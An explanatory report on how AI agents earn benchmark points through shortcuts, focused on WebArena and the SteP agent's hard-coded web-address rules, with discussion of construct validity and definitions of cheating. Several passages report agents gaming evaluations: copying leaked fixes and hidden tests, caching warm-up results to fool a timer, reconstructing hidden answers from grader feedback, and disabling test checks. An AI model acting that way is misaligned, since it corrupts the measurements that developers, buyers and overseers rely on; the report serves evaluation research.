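# Benchmark shortcuts: how AI agents score well without the ability a test is meant to measure

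## What a benchmark score claims and how the claim can fail

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmark scores to compare AI systems. Many older benchmarks for language models consist of questions with known answers. Newer ones often test agents, which are language models that act in several steps through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tasks are jobs such as finding a fact in a shop's records or repairing a program, and readers take a high score to mean that the agent is good at jobs of that kind.

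The inference from score to ability sometimes fails because an agent can gain credit through a feature of the test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Such a route is a shortcut if it breaks no stated rule. Judging whether an agent earned its score requires first knowing how the test produces scores.

### One task, from instruction to score

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working imitations of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site for shared software projects and the back office of an online store, all filled with data from real sites. The imitations run on the tester's own machines, so every agent sees the same pages. The benchmark has 812 tasks, and in one of them the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations.

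The agent receives the instruction and a description of the current page: its address, the open tabs and the content. The content can be a text outline in which every button and link has a number. The model replies with one action from a short list. It can click a numbered element, type, scroll, switch tabs, go back, or go directly to a web address that it writes. The browser carries out the action, the model receives a new page description, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of steps. On this task, a competent agent would find the order records, count the cancelled orders for each customer and return one name.

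The model works within a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control code that let a text generator operate a browser. Zhou and colleagues' scaffold included an overview of the browser, the permitted actions, many rules and two worked examples. Small changes to the scaffold affect the score. Adding an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible cut GPT-4's success rate from 14.41% to 11.70%, because GPT-4 then gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's rate from 6.16% to 8.75%. The score therefore applies to the model and the scaffold together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the evaluation of an agent in the same way.

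When the agent stops, a grader turns what it did into a score. For the cancellations task, the grader is a single line of code that awards a point only if the agent's answer is identical to the stored reference, "Samantha Jones". Other WebArena tasks have looser graders. Some accept any answer that contains the reference, and some use a language model to decide whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. When the task is to change something, such as posting to a forum, a program checks that the post exists on the site. The overall score is the share of tasks that the agent passes. Computer science students passed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks.

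Each run also leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, actions, pages opened and results, but the cancellations grader does not use it. Grading only the result makes sense because a job on the web usually has several valid solutions. Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. But a correct answer reached by an invalid approach gets the same score, so an agent that guessed the name earns the same point as one that counted the orders.

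### The condition a score has to meet

A point for working out who cancels most often in an imitation shop matters only as evidence of the intended ability, here finding things out on websites. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly, whereas a capability can be measured only through its signs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which a task stands in for the phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. With 29 expert reviewers, the team examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence that this chain holds.

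A benchmark score does not always measure the ability it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an agent's score supports a claim about an ability only when the agent needs that ability to succeed on the test. If the agent can earn a point without the ability, the point alone doesn't show whether the agent used it.

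Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the requirement into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Inferring an ability from a score requires both, because a passing grade must mean that the agent completed the task, and completing the task must mean that it has the ability.

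Zhu and colleagues' starkest case comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service jobs. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returns nothing also passes those tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this empty agent, which cannot look up a booking or read a ticket rule, succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

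The words "if and only if" also cover the opposite error, in which a faulty test fails a capable agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. One of the test's faults was that its grader required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After the test was repaired and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. A low score can therefore mislead as badly as a high one, although only a high score raises the question of shortcuts.

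Shao and colleagues divide a test into four parts to locate where an agent might score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. They write the test as P = {E, I, S, V}, where E is the environment, I is the information flow, S is the scoring function and V is verification.

The environment (E) is everything the agent works in, including the sites, files and programs and any state left over from the previous run. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

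Information flow (I) covers what reaches the agent, whether or not the designers meant it to. Shao and colleagues give an example from causal discovery, which means working out from data alone which variables cause which. The program that generated the data happened to list every cause before its effects. Code that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 without having to infer the direction of each cause, which is the hard part of the problem.

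The scoring function (S) assigns the credit. On one task, an agent was asked to summarize a book chapter, but it read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The grader still gave it full marks. The agent had not exploited anything, but its score was worthless as evidence that it could summarize.

Verification (V) is separate from scoring and supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark where agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, a second AI agent checks every transcript for signs that the agent gamed the evaluation, and the developers validated this auditor against human judgement. The cancellations task on WebArena has an environment, an information flow and a scoring function, but no such check.

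### Earlier forms of the problem

Researchers found the same failure in simpler systems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of models that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach, because they relied on the grass. A model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The language model BERT chose the right line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not". In such cases the test items usually come from the same pool as the training items, so the accidental cue appears in both, and the score doesn't show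 whether the model used the cue or the skill. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result, a rule they adapted from animal psychology.

Shortcuts also appear in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and by then they had collected about 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it circled through the same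 blocks and never finished the race. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had already built small test worlds that score the intended behaviour with a performance function hidden from the agent. Krakovna and colleagues make two points that also apply to benchmarks. Flipping the block is a good result when testing whether an algorithm can maximise a reward, but a bad one for someone who wants the blocks stacked. A strong algorithm may also find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

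### Why agents have more room

A model that answers a fixed question only receives and returns text. It may have memorised the answer or may pick up a cue in the wording, but unlike an agent, it cannot look for more information. Shao and colleagues audited transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks and describe cases that depend on four different abilities of agents.

An agent can find a task's solution by searching for it. One agent had to add an import feature to the software of Open Library, an online book catalogue. It copied the project's public repository, searched the history for the change that had added the feature, and took the solution files from there. An agent can also find the solution by opening files within its reach. On a repair task for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the corrected code and the hidden tests were readable inside the agent's own container. The agent compared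 its files with the corrected code, then submitted the known fix.

Agents can also change the state of the system that measures them. One test of code speed used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed phase. The agent's code stored its results during the warm-up, so the test timed a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Feedback can also reveal hidden answers. During the construction of the EdgeBench benchmark, an agent made more than 400 submissions and reconstructed the hidden targets from the error reported for each case.

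Competent engineers search, read files, cache results and respond to feedback every day, so an agent that does these things to raise its score need not look suspicious or break any rule. Shao and colleagues write that "every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task." A tester could block many of these shortcuts by taking the tools away, but the test would then be less like real work, and realism was the reason for testing agents.

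Another difference is that the cow classifier had to learn its cue during training, whereas an agent can work out a shortcut during a run, from whatever it happens to find. Which shortcuts are usable therefore depends on the agent as well as the test. A better agent may read a file that last year's agents never opened, so a benchmark that was sound when it was released can become unsound without any change to its tasks.

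### Small tests and the lookup table

The people who build an agent can introduce a shortcut before any run begins. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, and that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many of them.

For WebArena, the table would need 812 rows, one per task. The row for the cancellations task would store "Samantha Jones", and the grader would award the point. For a task that requires a change to a site, the row would store a list of clicks and keystrokes. Testers can reset the sites to an identical starting state, and the sites respond to the same actions in the same way. This reproducibility makes comparisons between agents fair, but it also means that, in principle, a recorded sequence works every time the agent replays it. The table would therefore get full marks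 without being able to browse the web.

Overfitting means fitting a system to the particular items of a test, so that it does better on them than on new items of the same kind. A lookup table of answers would be easy to spot, but milder forms of overfitting are not. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so a developer who studied the templates could cover the whole benchmark with a few hundred rules. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a much more serious problem than contamination, the leaking of test items into a model's training data. Contamination only exposes the model to the items, whereas a developer can program knowledge of them directly into the agent. This can happen without bad faith, since a developer who keeps every change that raises the score will accumulate such rules unintentionally.

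Adding more tasks would help only somewhat. It would make the table longer, but Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain shortcut opportunities. Agent runs are also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that one pass through SWE-bench's more than 2,000 programming tasks, capped at $4 each, could cost over $8,000.

Held-out tasks are the more direct defence, because agent developers can't build a table of answers to tasks they never see. Of the 33 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, 17 had no held-out set and no indication that one was planned. WebArena had no held-out set of unseen web tasks, and SteP, then the top agent on its leaderboard, relied on rules that its developers had written for WebArena's tasks.

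## A worked case: web-address shortcuts on WebArena's cloned sites

SteP has a rule for opening user profiles on WebArena's imitation of Reddit. The agent adds `/user/` and the person's name to the forum's base address and goes directly to that page. WebArena allows this, and the pattern always works on the cloned site. The agent therefore never has to find the page, although finding pages is a large part of what WebArena's designers wanted to test. Kapoor and colleagues used this rule to show how an agent can overfit to a benchmark.

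### Sites with fixed addresses

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's sites from open-source software. The forum runs on Postmill, a counterpart of Reddit, and has 661,781 user accounts and 127,390 posts across 95 subreddits (topic forums). The shop has about 90,000 products. Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing the site's program and data, so every tester runs the same version.

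The address patterns on WebArena's Reddit clone will not change for as long as people use that version of the benchmark. On the clone, a subreddit's address contains `/f/` and a profile's address contains `/user/`. The live Reddit also uses `/user/` for profiles, but it uses `/r/` for subreddits. An agent that had memorised the clone's patterns would therefore find profiles on the real site but not subreddits.

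An agent can learn the patterns from the addresses in its page descriptions and use them through `goto`, which opens any address the model writes. People also type and edit addresses, so this action is not artificial.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and one of their rules was that a task should take more than one or two actions. "Click the science subreddit" was too simple, but posting a greeting there was acceptable. The rule works less well when an agent can enter web addresses directly. One task asks the agent to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user on the GitLab site. The grader compares the final page's address with a stored one, which ends in `merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`. An agent that knew this pattern could in principle pass with a single `goto`, although a person would probably go through a menu or two.

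Other graders also rely on fixed addresses. When the task is to post a question about New York, the grader checks the new post's address for `/f/nyc` before it checks the text. Varying the address patterns between runs would mean rewriting these graders as well.

### A stack of hand-written policies

Earlier agents often could not navigate a site well enough to finish a task with several steps, and *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) started from this failure. The natural remedy is to put directions in the prompt, but directions for every site and kind of task make the prompt very long, and the model then tends to overlook the part it needs.

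The team therefore divided the directions into policies. In SteP, a policy is a prompt with instructions and examples for one recurring subtask, such as finding an order or listing the commits (saved changes) in a software project. They grouped WebArena's task templates by what the tasks required and wrote a library of 14 policies. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and each prompt stayed under 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

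A stack controls which policy is active. A stack is a pile in which only the top item is in use, and Sodhi and colleagues write it as ⟨π₀ | π₁ | … | πᵢ⟩, where π₀ is the base policy that receives the task and πᵢ is the policy now in control. At each step, the model receives the top policy's prompt, the current page and the history of that policy alone. It can then do one of three things:

- It can issue a browser action, such as a click. The stack stays as it is, and the result goes into the active policy's history.
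- It can call another policy. The new policy goes on top of the stack with an empty history, and nothing happens in the browser.
- It can finish. The active policy comes off the stack, and any answer it produced goes into the history of the policy below, which resumes control.

A policy can call any other policy or itself. Suppose the task is to find every commit that a certain user has made in any project. A policy for searching lists goes through the projects, and for each project it calls a second copy of itself to go through the commits. The model chose this sequence during the run from the policies available, without the developers having specified it.

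Sodhi and colleagues' main claim is about this arrangement, and the evidence for it is good. Successful runs with the stack used 22,700 tokens on average. Runs with the same kind of guidance in one prompt of up to 8,000 tokens used 52,000, and fewer of them succeeded.

### Two routes to a profile

The policy for profiles is `find_user`. An agent would typically use it for a task from the template "Like submissions {user} in {subreddit}", which requires upvoting one person's posts. If the person is AdamCannon, an example name in the SteP prompt, the run would go as follows.

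1. The base policy's prompt lists the available policies with a short description of each. The model replies `find_user [AdamCannon]`, and that policy goes on top of the stack.
2. The prompt for `find_user` directs the model to look at the site's base address and add the suffix `/user/user_name`. The model replies with a `goto` action and an address ending in `/user/AdamCannon`.
3. The browser opens the profile, which lists everything that AdamCannon has posted.
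4. The model sees the `goto` among its past actions and finishes. The base policy resumes control on the right page.

The whole search takes one browser action. Without the rule, an agent would have to find a link with the person's name, most likely on one of their posts. It might open the subreddit and scan the posts page by page, or try the search box and work out which results are relevant. It could click the wrong thing at any point, and every step counts towards a limit, which was 30 in Zhou and colleagues' runs.

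Sodhi and colleagues do not describe the clicks that `find_user` replaces, but another policy in the library shows how an agent navigates the same forum by clicking. To find a subreddit, the agent has to open the Forums page, notice that it shows only some of the forums, switch to the alphabetical list, and choose the name closest to the request, which may be vague. This requires reading and judgement, whereas `find_user` only requires the agent to copy a name into an address.

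Reaching the profile does not complete the task, and SteP's failures show that much of it remained difficult. On the upvoting template, SteP succeeded in half of the attempts, compared with 17% for the best earlier agent. Sodhi and colleagues do not report which policies ran in those attempts, so the improvement may not come from the address rule.

Like the profile rule, the `list_products` policy works through addresses. To sort the shop's products by price, the model must add `?product_list_order=price` to the current address instead of using the sorting menu. To show only items under $25, it adds `?price=0-25` instead of using the price filter.

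Other policies contain knowledge of the cloned sites unrelated to web addresses. One tells the agent to leave "CMU", the abbreviation of Carnegie Mellon University, out of map searches because the search box cannot interpret it. Another gives the menu path to customer reviews in the store's back office. The policy for orders states that an order's delivery address cannot be changed, so the agent does not have to discover this limitation. It also tells the agent to reply "N/A" to such requests, which is the response that WebArena's graders expect for impossible tasks.

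The developers clearly consulted the test tasks when they wrote the policies. The prompt illustrates the customer search with the phone number 8015551212, and Zhou and colleagues print a WebArena task that requires finding the customer with that exact number. The prompt does not include the customer's name, so the model still has to look it up.

### How much the policies added

On their project page, Sodhi and colleagues report a WebArena success rate of 35.8% for SteP, the figure Kapoor and colleagues discuss. This was more than double the 14.41% of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points above the runner-up on the leaderboard. The version of the SteP paper with the full breakdown gives 33.5%, on 804 of the 812 tasks.

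Kapoor and colleagues noticed the eight missing tasks when they examined the evaluation. Counting all eight as failures would lower the score only from 33.5% to about 33.2%. In the logs, they also found a more serious fault. The cloned forum limits how often a user can post. In one run, the agent had to ask a Pittsburgh subreddit where new drivers could practise, and the site refused the post. The agent correctly concluded that it could not continue and stopped with "N/A". The evaluation recorded a success even though nothing had been posted. Kapoor and colleagues do not say how many runs this affected. The posting limit could also lower the score, because posting tasks that run one after another are more likely to fail.

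To find out where the improvement came from, Sodhi and colleagues compared SteP with agents given instructions and examples from the same policies in a single prompt, without a stack. They limited the prompt to 4,000 tokens in one version and 8,000 in the other. The 4,000-token version succeeded on 20% of tasks. The results by site for the 8,000-token version are below.

| Site | Best earlier agent | Single prompt, 8,000 tokens | SteP |
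|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 20% | 20% | 37% |
| Store back office | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Forum | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| GitLab | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| Map | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| All tasks | 15% | 23% | 33% |

The last two columns are reasonable evidence that the stack helps, since it raised the overall rate by 10 points over a long single prompt. They do not show how much the site-specific knowledge contributed, because both agents had it. Measuring that would require a version of SteP with the stack but only general advice in its policies, which Sodhi and colleagues did not run. They also did not test SteP without the address rules.

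The forum had by far the largest improvement of any site, from 11% for the best earlier agent to 59% for SteP. Only two of the 14 policies are for the forum, `find_subreddit` and `find_user`, and both only bring the agent to the right page. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the gains were largest on the forum and the shop because the policies covered more of the task types there. This suggests that hand-written navigation help accounted for much of the improvement, although the forum is also the site where Kapoor and colleagues found the grading error. It is not known how many of the forum's points depended on `/user/`.

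### What happens when a site changes

Kapoor and colleagues' main criticism is that policies written for WebArena's own tasks may stop working when a website changes. They call such change drift. If the forum's operators moved profiles from `/user/name` to some other pattern, `find_user` would send the agent to a page that no longer existed. A person would look for a link instead, but the policy contains no other method. It also directs the model to confirm its arrival by checking its past actions, not the page, so the model could hand control back from an error page as if it had found the profile.

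Kapoor and colleagues reached this conclusion by reading the policy. They did not test the conclusion by changing the forum's addresses and running SteP again, and an ordinary WebArena score cannot show whether it is right because WebArena's sites never change. They think meaningful evaluation requires a test of drift, but they admit that one would be hard to build. The benchmark's developers would have to collect real changes to websites, add them to the test and keep them secret so that agent developers could not write policies for the new versions too.

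They add that small risks accumulate, because an agent may have to call policies dozens of times in one task. If a task needs n successful calls, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. When each call works 99% of the time, a task with 30 calls succeeds with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% per call, it succeeds about 21% of the time.

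Thirty calls would be a lot for WebArena, where SteP took 10 actions per task on average. With 10 calls at 99% reliability each, the agent would complete about 90% of tasks. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is reasonable for occasional slips such as a misread page or a wrong click, but not for drift. Once the profile pattern has changed, `find_user` fails every time, while the policies for the shop work as well as before. Calling the same policy again adds no further risk, so the risk from drift depends on how many different policies a task needs. If each policy had a 99% chance of still working after a redesign, a task that used three of them would have a 97% chance of still working, and a task that used all 14 would have an 87% chance.

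The compounding argument therefore fits everyday errors better than drift. A single changed pattern is enough to make every task that relies on the address rule fail, so the case against the rule does not depend on the compounding argument.

### What SteP's developers were trying to do

SteP's defenders can reply that its developers never promised an agent for unfamiliar websites. The developers aimed to show that a small set of policies, written by people who know the work, can combine to handle many tasks. The first limitation they list is that, for any new domain, someone who knows the domain has to identify the common subtasks and write a prompt for each by hand.

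The method also did well outside WebArena. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple browser exercises, the team wrote policies from 10 demonstrations covering six tasks, and the agent then averaged a 96% success rate over 45 tasks. SteP also searched for flights on the live sites of three airlines after receiving a demonstration from only one of them. Sodhi and colleagues report that it carried over to the other two, while the single-prompt agent did not. These results show that combining policies can work in other settings, but neither experiment tested the 14 policies written for WebArena.

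Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this defence. They describe the developers' goal as "creating composable policies for accomplishing fixed tasks that are known apriori" and agree that SteP's design makes sense for that purpose. Two of the developers, Sodhi and Yoav Artzi, commented on a draft of the criticism. The dispute is about how other people read the leaderboard. A company choosing a web agent will probably take 35.8% as an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on the websites its staff use, and WebArena gives it no reason to think otherwise.

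How misleading the figure is depends on what the company wants. If it wants to automate a known list of jobs on a few internal systems that rarely change, it could write its own policies, as SteP's developers did, and a score earned with such policies is relevant evidence. The score shows that GPT-4 Turbo could choose the right policy, follow its directions and complete about a third of a varied set of tasks, but that it failed on the rest even with directions written for the sites.

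A company that wants an agent for sites nobody has prepared it for learns much less from SteP's score. Kapoor and colleagues predict that SteP's accuracy would be "drastically lower" on new websites because none of the hard-coded policies would apply, but they did not measure the drop. The closest available comparison is with Zhou and colleagues' earlier GPT-4 agents, which had no policy library and scored about 15%. This comparison is rough because those agents also lacked the stack and used an older version of GPT-4.

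### Later scores and other cloned sites

By March 2026, CodeFuse AI's agent OpAgent ranked first on a WebArena leaderboard run by the company Steel. It scored 71.6%, twice SteP's 35.8% and within seven points of the 78.24% that Zhou and colleagues' students achieved. The leaderboard entry lists the agent and its developer but not the agent's instructions, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpAgent works out each site for itself or, like SteP, has directions for WebArena's sites.

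Scores are also harder to compare over time because researchers no longer all use the same version of WebArena. For example, *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* reports results from 2026 on WebArena-Verified, a release with audited tasks and stricter grading. Its scores are not directly comparable with SteP's.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger successor with 300 new tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, which imitate services such as Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. Two general-purpose coding agents share the best result of 62.3%, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Both received the task, a list of the sites they could use, and tools for operating a browser and handling audio and video.

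Hand-written rules would help an agent less on WebArena-Pro than on WebArena. Each task has its own template, so a developer cannot cover three or four tasks by solving one. The developer also has more sites to learn. Two of the applications store files, for instance, but organise folders and permissions differently.

Agents can still take the address shortcut, however, because the standard set of actions includes `goto` and each application has a fixed local address. Kerboua and colleagues score some tasks partly on whether the agent performed certain steps, such as searching or filtering, and one kind of grader checks for these steps by looking for patterns in the addresses the agent visited. An agent that typed the address of a filtered list could therefore get the same credit from this grader as one that used the filter.

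An agent may be able to use such shortcuts without a rule from its developers. Several of the applications, including Nextcloud, Mattermost and Metabase, are widely used open-source programs with public documentation. A model could have learned their address patterns in training, and then reading the agent's prompt would not reveal the shortcut. Kerboua and colleagues do not report how often agents wrote their own addresses, so it is unknown whether this affected the scores.

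The WebArena-Pro team did measure a different shortcut. They ran some agents on the benchmark's 79 tasks involving audio or video without the tools for listening or watching. Claude Opus 5.5 still completed 26.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.0% with the tools. Some answers were available from titles, descriptions or preview images. On the 43 tasks that the team judged impossible to solve from such clues, the model's success rate without the tools was 14.0%.

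REAL also uses cloned sites. *WAREX* (2025) describes 112 REAL tasks on replicas of sites such as Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn, and reports that agents reach these replicas over the open internet. According to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), REAL has eleven replicas. Scripts check whether the agent has left a site in the right state, and a language model grades answers to open-ended questions against a rubric. Neither check depends on how the agent reached a page. If the replicas have predictable addresses, an agent that typed them would earn the same credit as one that clicked through to them. This follows from how REAL assigns credit and is not evidence that any agent has gained points this way.

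## Telling a shortcut from cheating and from legitimate knowledge

SteP's address rule didn't break any instructions, but Kapoor and colleagues object to treating SteP's score as evidence of general web skill. Whether a way of earning points is fair depends on what people take the score to show.

In a transcript, a shortcut can look much like cheating or like ordinary competence. A shortcut breaks no stated rule, whereas cheating means gaining credit by a route that the rules forbid, by reading the answer key or by tampering with the grader. Task-specific knowledge is what an employer would expect a competent worker to know about the site, tool or field. Four questions help to tell them apart:

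1. Did the rules or instructions forbid the route?
2. Did the route replace the intended ability?
3. Would the route still work on a changed site or a new task?
4. Did the people who reported the score disclose the route?

The answer key and the grader are off limits even if the instructions don't mention them. The answer key is the material testers keep for grading, such as stored answers and hidden tests. It doesn't include public web pages that happen to contain a solution, so using one is cheating only if the instructions forbid it.

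To decide whether a route replaced the intended ability, a reader has to name the ability and ask whether an agent without it could have taken the same route. For example, an agent that cannot navigate a forum can still add a name to a web address. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe agents that were supposed to break into a server through a particular known flaw. Some instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which requires no understanding of the flaw.

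That attack would probably work on many other servers, so a shortcut can also work on new tasks. The question about changed sites and new tasks is more useful for exposing knowledge of the test itself. Suppose an agent opens one forum profile, notices the pattern in its address and edits the name to reach another profile. If the forum's operators changed the pattern, this agent could see and use the new one, but SteP's rule would fail. Both agents might send the same `goto` action, but SteP got the pattern from its developers, while this agent learned it from the site during the run.

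Disclosing a shortcut lets other people correct for it, but doesn't change what the score measures. Kapoor and colleagues could criticise the address rule because SteP's prompts were public.

### Broken rules and spoiled measurements

Whether a method broke the rules doesn't determine whether it replaced the ability being tested. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which they think a permitted action spoiled the measurement. The task, from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, was to write one strong program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight each other. The program played each opponent for 100 rounds in a row and could keep some memory between rounds. The agent worked this out and wrote a program that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds, recorded which won and used that one for the rest.

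No rule forbade this, but Shao and colleagues consider the score misleading. They count it as poor evidence of skill in designing a strong program because the program depended on meeting the same opponent many times in a row. Someone who considers adapting to an opponent part of the game could disagree about which ability the test is meant to measure.

A forbidden action can also leave the score unchanged. MLS-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve machine-learning methods, marks the part of the code that an agent may edit. Shao and colleagues treat an edit outside that part as a breach of the rules, but call the score misleading only if undoing the edit would make an inflated score collapse. They apply the same reasoning to an agent that opens a file of held-out data but does not use it. An agent that copies exposed labels into its answer but receives no credit from the grader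 has not inflated its score either.

The same action can be a shortcut or cheating, depending on the instructions. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had agents repair real software projects under two sets of instructions. The standard instructions neither allowed nor prohibited looking up the fix that the project's own programmers had later written, while the stricter ones prohibited it. An agent that downloaded the fix was therefore taking a shortcut under the standard instructions and cheating under the stricter ones. In both cases, passing the task would be equally weak evidence that the agent could repair the software itself.

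Official bodies draw the line in different places. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into two categories:

- Solution contamination means that the agent gets hold of information that improperly reveals the solution, for example by finding a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise.
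- Grader gaming means that the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. One agent disabled the checks in a program so that it would pass its tests.

NIST adds in its background notes that a solution can be cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule, because what matters for the measurement is whether it violates the evaluator's intent. This definition is close to Shao and colleagues' standard, and it covers many routes that this report, which defines cheating more narrowly, counts as shortcuts.

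The UK's AI Security Institute relies more on rules about what an agent may do, whereas NIST starts from whether the score is a valid measure. The computer security news site CyberScoop quotes the institute's definition of cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that an agent takes to reach a goal by an unintended route. The words "out of scope" let this definition cover some actions that no one thought to prohibit.

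A rule-based definition is easier to apply, because a reader can compare a transcript with the instructions without deciding what the test measures. But the result depends on how carefully someone wrote the instructions. If they don't mention looking up a fix, then on a strict reading, an agent whose score comes largely from copied fixes has broken no rules.

Shao and colleagues' standard avoids this problem and suits a reader who wants to know whether a score was earned. However, it only works if people agree on the intended ability, and benchmark designers do not always state it clearly. It also leaves out disobedience that does not affect the score. An agent that opens a forbidden file and gains nothing from it has earned its score but disobeyed an instruction, which matters to a company that plans to give it access to confidential files. NIST treats willingness to go against instructions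 as a separate and important issue. Using "cheating" for prohibited routes and "shortcut" for open ones lets a report record both whether the score was earned and whether the agent disobeyed.

### How general the claim is

An agent may do well on a Python benchmark but be unable to program in any other language. Kapoor and colleagues say that whether this is a problem depends on the agent's purpose and on how general an ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. They distinguish four levels of generality. The more general the claimed ability, the more the held-out material should differ from what the agent's developers have seen.

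| Level | What the benchmark tests | What testers should hold out | Benchmarks with suitable held-out material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight on a site that may be redesigned | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
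| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | Tasks across domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had suitable held-out material, although Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit to designers who only planned to add it. Eight others had held-out material, but not the kind their level of generality called for. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess that level because the designers had not made it clear.

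The `/user/` rule shows why the level matters. Suppose a company buys an agent to moderate its own forum, and the seller makes only a distribution-specific claim, that the agent can do the usual jobs on that forum as it is now. A human moderator would soon learn the address pattern, and nobody would say that using it avoided the real work. For this agent, the rule is task-specific knowledge, and a test on a copy of the forum gives useful evidence.

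If the seller also promises that the agent will keep working when the forum changes, the claim becomes task-specific in Kapoor and colleagues' sense. The rule is still useful knowledge, but a score from an unchanged copy of the forum is not evidence for that promise. The seller would need to show that the agent can find profiles after the pattern changes, or commit to updating the rule each time it does.

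If the claim is domain-general, meaning that the agent can use websites in general, then finding the right page on an unfamiliar site is a large part of the intended ability. A rule written for one forum replaces that step, so it is a shortcut. It would still be a shortcut under a general-purpose claim, because an agent's success in robotics would not show that it could find a page on a new website.

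Kapoor and colleagues could not confirm whether WebArena is meant to be a task-specific or a domain-general benchmark. They found some evidence that it is meant to be domain-general, since its designers had criticised earlier benchmarks for offering too little variety. Anyone reading a WebArena score on a leaderboard has to decide which kind of ability it is supposed to show before judging the address rule.

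### Seven boundary cases

The table below applies the four questions to seven routes. The intended ability is general web skill in the web cases and repairing software independently in the commit cases.

| Route | Forbidden? | Replaces the ability? | Works after a change? | Disclosed? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a well-known address, such as a public site's home page | No | No | Usually | Visible in the transcript | Legitimate knowledge |
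| Adding a hard-coded `/user/` suffix | No | Yes, for finding profiles | No, if the pattern changes | Yes, in SteP's prompts | Shortcut here, but fair for an agent sold to run one site |
| Opening a local answer file | Yes, in any test | Yes | No, if the file is gone | Only if testers share the transcript | Cheating |
| Reading past commits | No | No | Yes | Visible in the transcript | Legitimate knowledge |
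| Reading future commits | Depends on the instructions | Yes | No, on a new bug | Only if testers share the transcript | Shortcut, or cheating if prohibited |
| Submitting a published 60-comparator sorting network | No | Disputed | Only where a published answer exists | Yes, the task description mentions the route | Depends on the claim |
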